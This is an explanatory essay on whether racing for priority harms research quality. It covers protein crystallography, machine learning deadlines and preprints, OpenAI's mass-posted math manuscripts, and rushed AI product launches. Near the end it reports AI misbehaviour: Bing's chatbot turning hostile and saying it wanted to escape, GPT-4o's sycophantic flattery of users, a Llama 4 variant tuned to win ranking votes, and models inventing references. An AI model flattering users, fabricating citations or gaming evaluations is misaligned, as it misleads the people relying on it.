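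Now suppose the chemists want a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When nearly all of them use X-rays, each has a small chance of winning, and a chemist who switches to models has fewer competitors. Chemists keep switching until it would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning.

Here is an invented example of how well this can work. Suppose that *n* chemists using one method find the structure with probability *p*(1 − e^(−0.2*n*)), where *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and that the two methods never both succeed. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, they have a 49 percent chance of finding the structure. Under Kitcher's rule for switching, 14 prize-seekers end up using X-rays and 6 build models, which raises the chance to 68 percent. A planner who could assign the chemists would put 11 on X-rays and 9 on models,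 which would raise it to just under 70 percent.

However, this argument doesn't require one winner to take everything. If everyone using the successful method shared the prize equally, each chemist would expect the same reward as before and make the same choice. Giving runners-up more credit could therefore reduce haste while keeping scientists spread over different methods.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, so his chemists have no reason to publish a careless one. He found that prize-seekers in a large community may still all choose the same method. If a method needs many people before it produces anything, nobody gains by being the first to switch to it. Laboratory directors can help, because they can move a whole group at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions also influence how scientists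 divide the work, and that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice.

Michael Strevens extends this argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), where he argues that the rule allocates effort especially well when later successes add little benefit to society. Protein structures seem to fit, since each protein has one shape to find. But if the first team rushed, a drug designer may be able to use only the second team's structure, and the rule then gives most of the credit to the team with the less useful structure.

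### Misplaced and excessive credit

The rule works as its defenders describe only if credit goes to the right people in roughly the right amount. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that credit also depends on how news of a finding spreads among scientists, which can put marginalized groups at a disadvantage. Citations for protein structures show a similar problem. Little-known laboratories that beat well-regarded ones received less than half of their combined citations.

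The prize can also attract too many people. Suppose that each of two teams has an even chance of getting a project started, and that the first to finish takes all the credit. With one team, the chance of a result is 50 percent. A second team raises it by 25 points, to 75 percent. But the second team has a 37.5 percent chance of winning, because it sometimes beats a team that would have succeeded without it. A third of its expected reward therefore comes from displacing the other team rather than from making the discovery more likely. The second team may still be worth having if its result confirms the first. Hill and Stein list such overcrowding among the possible harms of competition that they don't measure.

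Clancy points out in *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* that a race can be wasteful even if nobody cuts corners. Teams may spend a lot to publish a few days or weeks sooner, which hardly benefits anyone else. In structural biology it hardly benefits the teams either, since those that came second by less than a month lost no citations.

### Extending a survey and redoing a crystal

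Haste does less harm when the next researcher can build on the hurried work. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who began collecting birds' eggs in 1958 to compare the proteins of different species. In 1960 he published a survey of more than 5,000 proteins from over 700 species. If he had feared a rival, he might have published a year earlier with only 350 species. Another ornithologist could then have added the rest without repeating any of Sibley's work.

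A crystallographer can't improve a rough structure this way. In Hill and Stein's example, she can spend a year growing crystals and building a model with a resolution of 2.5 angstroms, or rush and get 3.0 angstroms in six months. If she rushes, a second researcher who wants 2.5 angstroms has to grow better crystals, collect new data and build a new model, which takes a year. Together they spend eighteen months on a structure that the first could have produced in twelve.

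In many experiments, later analysis can't correct a mistake made in running the experiment. Hill and Stein mention the trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers accidentally received half doses, probably because of the extreme time pressure. Correcting the trial would have meant recruiting new volunteers.

### What would half a year be worth?

We have to weigh the eighteen months of work against the benefit of having a rough structure early. Suppose the second researcher starts when the rough structure comes out in month 6 and publishes the good one in month 18. A careful first team would have published the good one in month 12. Because of the rush, other scientists have a rough structure instead of nothing for six months, and then a rough structure instead of the good one for another six.

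Suppose also that a year of laboratory work costs $120,000, the figure that Hill and Stein mainly use for a whole structure. The extra half-year of work then costs $60,000. For the rush to pay, the early access must be worth at least $60,000 plus whatever users lose by waiting longer for the good structure. If the good structure is worth *V* dollars a year to them and the rough one a fraction *f* of that, the rush pays when

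*f* > 1/2 + 60,000/*V*.

If the good structure is worth $600,000 a year, the rough one must be worth at least 60 percent as much, so half a year of early access is worth at least $180,000. If the good structure is worth less than $120,000 a year, rushing can't pay off. This all assumes that somebody redoes the work. If 3.0 angstroms is good enough for everyone, the first researcher has saved six months.

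In practice, scientists usually wait much longer than a year for a better structure. When a later structure improved on the first, it took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version appeared after 4.1 years. If we ignore laboratory costs, rushing is worthwhile when *f* > 1 − *L*/*D*, where *f* is the rough structure's value as a fraction of the good one's, *L* is the time saved by rushing, and *D* is the time until a good structure replaces the rough one. If rushing saves half a year and the good structure takes 3.1 years to arrive, the rough structure must be worth at least 84 percent as much as the good one. Teams working on the most promising proteins actually saved about two and a half months, which raises the threshold to 93 percent, and few drug designers would value a rough structure that highly.

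### How much quality do later structures recover?

Hill and Stein estimated how good each structure would have been if university and company scientists had worked like structural genomics groups, who have less reason to race. They then took the best structure of each protein that anyone had deposited, including redeposits, which are later structures of a protein already in the archive. These best versions closed about 75 percent of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. If racing initially lowers the quality of the most promising structures by 0.39 standard deviations, a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations remains after the redeposits.

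That eases the worry about lasting damage, but it doesn't show that scientists were repairing hurried work. The best of several attempts will usually beat the first, and methods improve over time, so later teams would presumably have improved on many careful first structures too.

### Where the billions come from

Hill and Stein estimate that redoing low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. They count the hurried structure as the waste, because someone had to pay for a good one either way. In their example, the waste is the six months spent on the rough version, not the year spent reaching 2.5 angstroms. They therefore multiply the number of redeposits by the cost of one hurried structure.

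Nobody has measured that cost directly. Hill and Stein rely mainly on a 2017 report about the archive's economic value, which assumed that replicating each structure would cost $100,000 (about $120,000 in 2024 dollars). They also tried lower and higher figures, with four ways of counting redeposits. The totals below are in billions of dollars.

| Which structures count | Number | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
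|---|---|---|---|---|
| All repeats | 54,816 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Repeats outside detected races | 54,172 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Of those, improved in at least one component | 20,420 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Of those, improved in every component | 18,963 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The second count leaves out structures in detected races, because a team that didn't know about its rival wasn't trying to improve on the rival's work. The total varies almost threefold with the choice of count and twofold with the choice of cost. The counts are also uncertain. In their online appendix, Hill and Stein put the narrowest count at 21,793, which would raise the lowest total to $1.7 billion.

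These sums are a cost of racing only if scientists solved the proteins again because of racing. The two broader counts don't require the later structure to be better. Of the repeats outside detected races, only 38 percent improved on the first structure in any component. If scientists had solved the proteins again without regard to quality, we would expect about half of the new structures to be better by chance. The low share suggests that many repeats had a purpose other than improving on the first structure. Hill and Stein identify repeats by comparing protein chains, so a known protein with a new drug molecule attached would count as a repeat. Drug designers need such structures however good the first one was.

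The two narrower counts include only redeposits that improved on the first structure, but they include them whether or not the first team was in a race. Only 7.7 percent of new structures from ordinary laboratories were in a detected race. If redeposits were spread evenly over all proteins, those that followed a detected race would have cost between $0.1 billion and $0.7 billion. The true cost of racing could be higher, because many scientists hurry for fear of rivals who never appear, and contested proteins probably attract more repeat work. But even the $1.5 billion figure assumes that every improved redeposit was necessary because someone had rushed.

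Other assumptions also affect the estimate. A second team may save time by starting from the first structure, so the rushed work may not be entirely wasted. But the estimate also ignores the years that other researchers spend waiting for a better structure. Hill and Stein call their range conservative for that reason, and suggest that scientists could have avoided roughly 13 to 40 percent of spending in structural biology if nobody had raced. That share looks more like an upper limit on the cost of redoing hurried work. A better test would compare how often later teams redid structures from ordinary laboratories and from structural genomics groups, for equally promising proteins. The difference would be a fairer estimate of the repeat work that racing causes.

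### "Hands off"

Crystallographers once had a custom that prevented much of this duplication. When a team announced, often in a paper, that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein quote a historian who described the rule as "hands off" if someone else was working on a structure.

In their model, this is close to the ideal arrangement. Growing crystals is the uncertain step, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one team has grown them, a second team adds nothing, because any team that puts in the time will get the structure from the crystals. The successful team can then work for as long as it would without a rival.

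The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer structures remained unsolved. Structural biologists became secretive about their projects because they could no longer trust others to stay away from them. The custom also allowed a team that was slow or short of money to hold up work on an important protein for years, a weakness that the model leaves out. The model treats a lone scientist's timing as ideal because it assumes that she is as impatient for the result as the rest of society, but a patient waiting for a drug may be much more impatient than she is.

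Hill and Stein decline to say how competitive science should be. Competition may benefit everyone who uses scientific results, by making scientists work harder and rewarding the most able. But it may also discourage collaboration, crowd scientists into the same subjects and leave them little time to think. Hill and Stein's estimates don't cover any of these effects.

### When speed wins

The threshold 1 − *L*/*D* falls as *D* gets shorter, so rushing is most worthwhile when someone can quickly replace the rough result. If a good version arrives as soon as a careful team would have delivered it, even a slightly useful early version is a gain. Sibley's survey comes close to this case, because another ornithologist could easily have added the missing species.

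Users also need to be able to see the errors. The archive publishes the resolution of each structure, so a chemist can tell that a 3-angstrom model is too rough for her purpose. But a false positive from a small study looks just like a true one. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes disclosing a discovery, which happens on a particular date, from validating it, which can take any length of time and often takes longest for the most novel discoveries. If an early result misleads people in the meantime, *f* is negative, and publishing it early does harm.

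Finally, early access is worth more when people need the result urgently. The formula counts every month equally, but in an epidemic the first months may matter most. In the crystal example, if each of the six months gained is worth three times as much as each of the six months of delay, the rough structure needs to be worth only a quarter as much as the good one, instead of half, for the gain to offset the delay.

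The hurried first structure of the coronavirus's papain-like protease met all three conditions. The Surgisphere study was just as urgent, but readers couldn't inspect the records behind it.

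## Do deadlines and early preprints make machine learning research less reliable?

The hurried first structure of the coronavirus enzyme did more good than harm, because experts could see its faults and other laboratories soon replaced it. Researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, often say that flawed work in their field is also easy to spot and quick to replace. They post papers online within days of finishing them, many share their code, and anyone with a decent computer can rerun a small experiment. But they also face fixed deadlines and get credit according to when they post, and either pressure could lead a team to stop checking too soon.

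### Deadlines and posting dates

Machine learning researchers mostly publish at conferences. A large one such as NeurIPS takes submissions once a year, and a team that misses the deadline may wait months for the next comparable conference. Researchers also post preprints on arXiv, a free online archive that usually releases papers within a few days without peer review. Colleagues tend to credit an idea to whoever posted it first.

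A deadline makes a team hurry even when nobody else is working on its problem, so it is part of the general pressure to publish. It can even slow a race between teams, because a team that finishes two months early gains nothing at the conference by stopping and can use the time to run more checks. Preprints take away that spare time, because a rival can post one and claim the idea on any day of the year.

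Many conferences try to reduce the harm of being scooped by telling reviewers not to hold a recent preprint against a submission, typically if the preprint was posted in the two to four months before the deadline. This rule resembles the scoop protection that *eLife* offers biologists, but reviewers don't always follow it. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) surveyed 75 researchers who work on computer processing of human language, one of whom complained that reviewers expect authors to comment on every new preprint.

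### The complaint about flag-planting

In June 2017 Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, attacked a preprint that claimed to generate natural language with a fashionable technique. He thought its sentences were poor and its claims far too broad. He also objected to flag-planting, a complaint similar to Darwin's about the naming of barnacles. Flag-planting means posting a thin or unfinished paper early to claim an idea.

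Reiter (2017), in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, replied that papers at the top conferences also had major problems, though perhaps less drastic ones. Reviewers had approved those papers, so early posting couldn't be the whole explanation.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four bad habits in the field. Researchers presented speculation as explanation, failed to identify which change had improved their results, used mathematics to impress, and chose words that suggested more than they had shown. The two suspected that the field's rapid growth, shortage of experienced reviewers and incentives were to blame. They accepted that such problems correct themselves, but only because researchers keep arguing about standards.

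D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that results had improved faster than the rigor of experiments, and that this gap had sometimes slowed progress. They also worried that researchers tune a new method more carefully than the old one they compare it with. Suppose the new method is no better, and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. A team that runs the new method twenty times, reports the best score and runs the old method once will see an average lead of 0.93 points. If it also takes the best of twenty runs of the old method, the expected lead is zero.

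Those extra runs are easy to skip in the last week before a deadline, but also with months to spare, since they can only make the paper less impressive. Both papers argued from examples and didn't measure how much of the sloppiness came from deadlines or rivals.

### A ban on early preprints

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on language processing. For six years from 2018, its *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names between one month before the deadline and the conference's decision. The rule was meant to stop reviewers from learning who had written a paper, but it also kept authors from using named preprints to claim credit for ideas during those months.

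The ban didn't end the race, because researchers could still post before it began. Anyone who wanted an early claim just had to finish a month sooner, which a graduate student told Pranav and colleagues was easier for well-resourced institutions. Critics also pointed out that a young researcher might have to keep her paper hidden while similar work appeared online. ACL adopted a new policy on January 12, 2024, and dropped the ban starting with the February 15 deadline.

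Early posting then became much more common. Pranav and colleagues found that the share of papers at ACL's conferences with a preprint online during review rose from 19.9 percent in 2023 to 47.8 percent in 2025. Nearly 60 percent of the researchers they surveyed thought the field was moving too fast, but about half liked being able to share work sooner. About a quarter thought quality was declining, and 40 percent worried about preprints overshadowing their own work.

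Early posting may also raise review scores. Among accepted papers from the 50 institutions that publish most, those with a preprint scored 3.25 out of 5 and those without one scored 3.05. Pranav and colleagues attribute the difference to favoritism toward prominent institutions, though teams may also post their better papers earlier. They didn't measure mistakes in the papers, so their results don't show whether early posting makes research less reliable.

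The end of the ban makes it possible to test this. If early posting encourages carelessness, papers at ACL's conferences should have gotten worse after February 2024, compared with papers at conferences that had always allowed preprints. The comparison is necessary because AI writing tools were spreading through the whole field at the same time.

ACL has also tried to loosen the deadlines by reviewing papers in several cycles a year and letting authors commit a reviewed paper to a conference later. ACL Rolling Review's *Response to ACL 2023 Questions* explains that the hope is for authors to submit papers as they become ready. But fewer papers arrived in cycles that weren't immediately followed by a conference deadline, so many authors apparently still worked toward the conferences. In January 2025 an ACL committee recommended cutting the cycles from six to five a year (ACL, 2025). Even a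 perfect rolling system would ease only the deadline pressure, since a rival could still post a preprint first.

### References to papers that nobody wrote

NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers for references it couldn't trace. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company's experts concluded that 100 references, in 53 papers, were probably made up. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers without catching them.

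Language models sometimes invent references, giving a plausible title and list of authors for a paper that doesn't exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three ACL conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In the related field of computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of invented references at one conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

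An invented reference proves that the authors didn't check that reference, but not that they were careless with their experiments or short of time. Biomedical journals mostly take submissions all year round, yet invented references have become more common there too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who found invented references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The spread of AI writing tools explains this rise better than deadlines do.

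At NeurIPS the rate was about one paper in 91, five times the biomedical rate for the same year. Deadlines might account for some of that difference, but the two teams used different methods to find the references, and machine learning researchers probably use language models more than doctors do. Comparing papers within one conference would be more informative, since its records show which authors submitted in the final hours. The same authors' papers from years when they were less rushed could serve as a control, because people who always finish late may also be careless in other ways.

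In October 2025, arXiv responded to the flood of text by no longer taking computer science review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Researchers can still post ordinary research papers without peer review, so the rule does little to stop them from posting early to claim credit for an idea.

### Results that don't reproduce

Reproducibility audits come closer to measuring whether the research is right. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to rebuild the methods in 255 machine learning papers without using the original code, and succeeded with about 64 percent. The papers went back to 1984, and he found no sign that newer ones were harder to reproduce. They might have been if the field's faster pace had made papers much less reliable, though his sample ended in 2017.

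Another common fault is data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the data a program learns from. Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect pneumonia and then tests it on other X-rays of the same patients. The program may do well by recognizing the patients and fail with new ones. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reexamined studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars better than an old statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better.

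Most of the affected papers came from scientists applying machine learning to medicine, political science and other subjects, not from researchers rushing to meet a machine learning conference deadline. Many of these scientists probably didn't know how leakage happens, and more time would not have helped them unless someone had also told them what to look for.

### Errors in the tests themselves

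Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and companies quote the scores when they launch products. The benchmarks contain errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard math questions. In July OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken.

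Errors on this scale can distort benchmark scores. If 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct answer, a model that can solve 90 percent of the sound tasks will score 63, and one that can solve 80 percent will score 56. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven. Neither model could score above 70, and an observer might mistake that ceiling for a limit of the models. Other faults raise scores, as when a task accepts a program that doesn't work.

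Nobody has shown that haste caused these errors. The people who wrote the benchmarks may have hurried to publish first, but the problems are also so difficult that few people can check them. People may have noticed some mistakes only when models became good enough to give a right answer that the benchmark marked wrong.

### The case for posting early

Defenders argue that preprints reduce the harm of scooping. A researcher who posts a paper gets a public date for her work without waiting months for reviewers, so she no longer has to fear losing credit because a referee is slow. She can keep improving the paper after posting it, and arXiv keeps every version, so readers can see what she claimed and when.

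A researcher has little reason to improve an early preprint if colleagues give her full credit for the first version, however thin it is. The preprint's date protects careful researchers from losing priority during a slow review, but it also rewards those who post unfinished work to claim an idea first.

The other argument is that errors are found sooner when more people can look for them. Laboratories around the world refuted the LK-99 preprints within weeks. But those preprints had thousands of readers, and most of the tens of thousands of machine learning papers written each year have very few. An error in an obscure preprint may go unnoticed for just as long as one in an obscure journal.

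### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI tested that argument on an unusually large scale on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 preprints produced by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and quotes the company's warning that some of the results without a formal proof could contain issues.

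Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of OpenAI's main results have a formal proof, written in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check it line by line. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 out of 372 problems, or 34 percent. By either count, readers had to check most of the results themselves.

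A Lean proof can also be sound without proving what the paper claims, if the problem was translated into code incorrectly. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the translated problems matched the originals.

Earlier, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

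The day after the October manuscripts came out, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which had ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or clarify statements. Together these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, but a count after one day mainly reflects how much people had checked. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

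The quick withdrawals may not support early posting, because accounts disagree about who found the errors. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit. If OpenAI is right, it could have caught them before posting by waiting a few days. According to a company representative cited in the same article, OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

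The results have been only partly verified since then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Infobae also reports corrections to other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions.

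Some experts could recognize what they were reading. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a collection of mathematicians' first reactions, Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own techniques in two very different solutions. Others had more trouble. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Posting everything at once let anyone look for errors, but it also left mathematicians with hundreds of manuscripts to check, some over 100 pages long.

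OpenAI says that it hurried because of a rival on Navier–Stokes, at least in starting the work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous unsolved questions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI had heard that its competitor Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI announced its own solution a week later.

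The reasons for the October release were more mixed. In September OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but didn't name them, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group then urged AI companies to publish such results promptly. OpenAI may have wanted to stay ahead of Anthropic, but it was also doing part of what its critics had asked.

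OpenAI made its next major claim on October 26, when it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. This time it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided whether it was correct. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians were unhappy with this too, because they think secrecy makes needless errors more likely.

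## What went wrong in AI products launched to answer a rival?

Critics have blamed several faulty AI products on a release race, in which companies hurry to launch because a rival has launched or is about to. A mathematician can check a doubtful proof, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice often can't tell that the answer is wrong, and a faulty product may reach millions of people before its developer fixes it.

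As with cold fusion, we can blame a race for a fault only if the company felt pressure from a rival, someone skipped or overruled a check because of that pressure, and the check could have caught the fault. The table rates the evidence for each of these three links. "Strong" means the company admitted the point, anyone can verify it, or an established news organization confirmed it from documents or several insiders. "Moderate" means the evidence is a second-hand report or a reasonable inference.

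| Launch | Rival pressure | Check skipped or overruled | Check could have caught the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard advertisement (Google, February 2023) | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Bard release (Google, March 2023) | Strong | Strong, partly disputed | Strong |
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft, February 2023) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| AI Overviews (Google, May 2024) | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
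| Llama 4 ranking (Meta, April 2025) | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, April 2025) | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today.

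Google's plans changed within nine days. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, then met the executives who reviewed new technology and told them to speed up AI projects.

In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed products for ethical risks, told her staff that they might have to compromise. When Google scored products on their readiness for release, they still had to get 100 percent on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. These details come from *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance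 Journal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that by late January Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6. Search Engine Land notes that Microsoft had planned to present its own chatbot the next day. A Google advertisement showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A European telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004.

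Reuters spotted the mistake by February 8. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value that day. They attributed the fall to the error and to a disappointing company event, which added to fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors were punishing Google for being behind as well as for a careless answer, so it had reason to hurry as well as to slow down.

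Anyone who looked up the claim could have caught the error, but Coulter and Bensinger don't report whether anyone at Google tried. A Google spokesperson told them that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that a program using outside testers was starting that week. So Google advertised Bard's answers before that program began. According to Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*, staff called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum. The announcement resembled a flag-planting preprint, since the public couldn't use Bard for another six weeks.

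During those weeks, employees found more dangerous faults. One reported that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. An employee's message asking the company not to launch Bard reached nearly 7,000 colleagues. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release, but Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

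Accounts differ on how the company overruled the reviewers. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai had removed the reviewers' recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks, and that because Bard was an experiment, it wasn't the reviewers' job to say whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had hoped that the public would forgive Bard's shortcomings if it was called an experiment.

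Bard's release is the best-documented case of a company overruling a check under pressure from a rival. Google had withheld Meena, then released Bard over similar objections once it faced a successful competitor. The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because the technology had improved in the meantime. Google said that guardrails, disclaimers and continued training made Bard safer, and some employees thought it was already safer than competing chatbots. Neither investigation identified anyone whom Bard's advice had hurt, so how much the haste harmed users is much less clear than how it affected Google's decision.

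### A complaint from before the race

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a new Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. By February 14, some users were calling its replies "unhinged" (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

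Microsoft blamed the chatbot's problems on conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to copy a user's tone, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. In a follow-up post, it announced a limit of five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It later raised the conversation limit to six and let users choose between more precise and more creative answers, according to another Microsoft update.

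Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised against adding its model to Bing so quickly without further training. That training might have prevented Bing's hostile replies. Microsoft's own ethicists had also raised concerns, but mainly about disinformation and harm to people's critical thinking, so acting on those concerns might not have revealed that Bing became hostile in long conversations.

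A user in India had already described this behavior on November 23, 2022, complaining on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently confirm the exchange, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that those tests had informed the new Bing.

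Willison (2023) points out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the complaint came a week before ChatGPT appeared, so competition with ChatGPT can't have created the problem. Haste may still explain why Microsoft launched Bing without fixing it.

The clearest evidence of Microsoft's attitude is an email from March 2023, after the launch, in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that Microsoft could fix afterward. The earlier evidence is less direct. Chief executive Satya Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that AI was ready and then pushed every product team to adopt it. That fall, Microsoft also began breaking up one of its largest ethics teams. Microsoft was probably trying to overtake Google in search more than to answer ChatGPT, which came from its own partner.

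Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said experts from across the company had worked on Bing and hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft (2023) also said it had used state-of-the-art methods to find and reduce potential harms before release.

### Tests that missed the jokes

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above search results for everyone in the United States. One summary recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese in place, and another said that eating the right rocks was good for you, according to Fortune (2024).

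Google was still under pressure from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) describes a "desperate move to play catch up" at about this time. But this general pressure doesn't show that Google cut a particular test short. In *AI Overviews*, its explanation of the errors, Google said it had asked people to try to make the feature fail, tested it on samples of typical searches, and tried it on part of its search traffic.

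Typical searches were unlikely to expose these mistakes. Google said that before the answer spread online, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat. Few serious pages addressed the question, so the summary relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

Testers could have found such faults by searching for topics that people mostly joke about online. In its account, Google doesn't explain why its testers missed them when they tried to make the feature fail. The testers may have lacked time, or may not have thought of jokes as a danger.

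Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice, tried to detect nonsensical questions, and restricted summaries on health. Fortune reported in June that the glue advice was still appearing.

### A model tuned for voters

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models. Its announcement, quoted by Willison, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. LMArena ranks models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the experimental version came second but was not the one Meta released.

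LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that Meta's experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it for the ranking. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version placed below several older models when LMArena tested it.

The ranking misled people about the product, but it isn't good evidence of haste, because Meta did extra work to make a special version and more time wouldn't have stopped it from entering that version. The case shows how competition for a high score can lead a company to improve whatever voters reward. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. LMArena then tightened its rules, which was the main documented correction in this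 case.

### "Slightly off"

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to launch a model update. Standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call."

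The testers hadn't identified the fault as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. If OpenAI had delayed the update to investigate the testers' doubts, it might well have found the problem, but it would first have had to work out what was bothering them.

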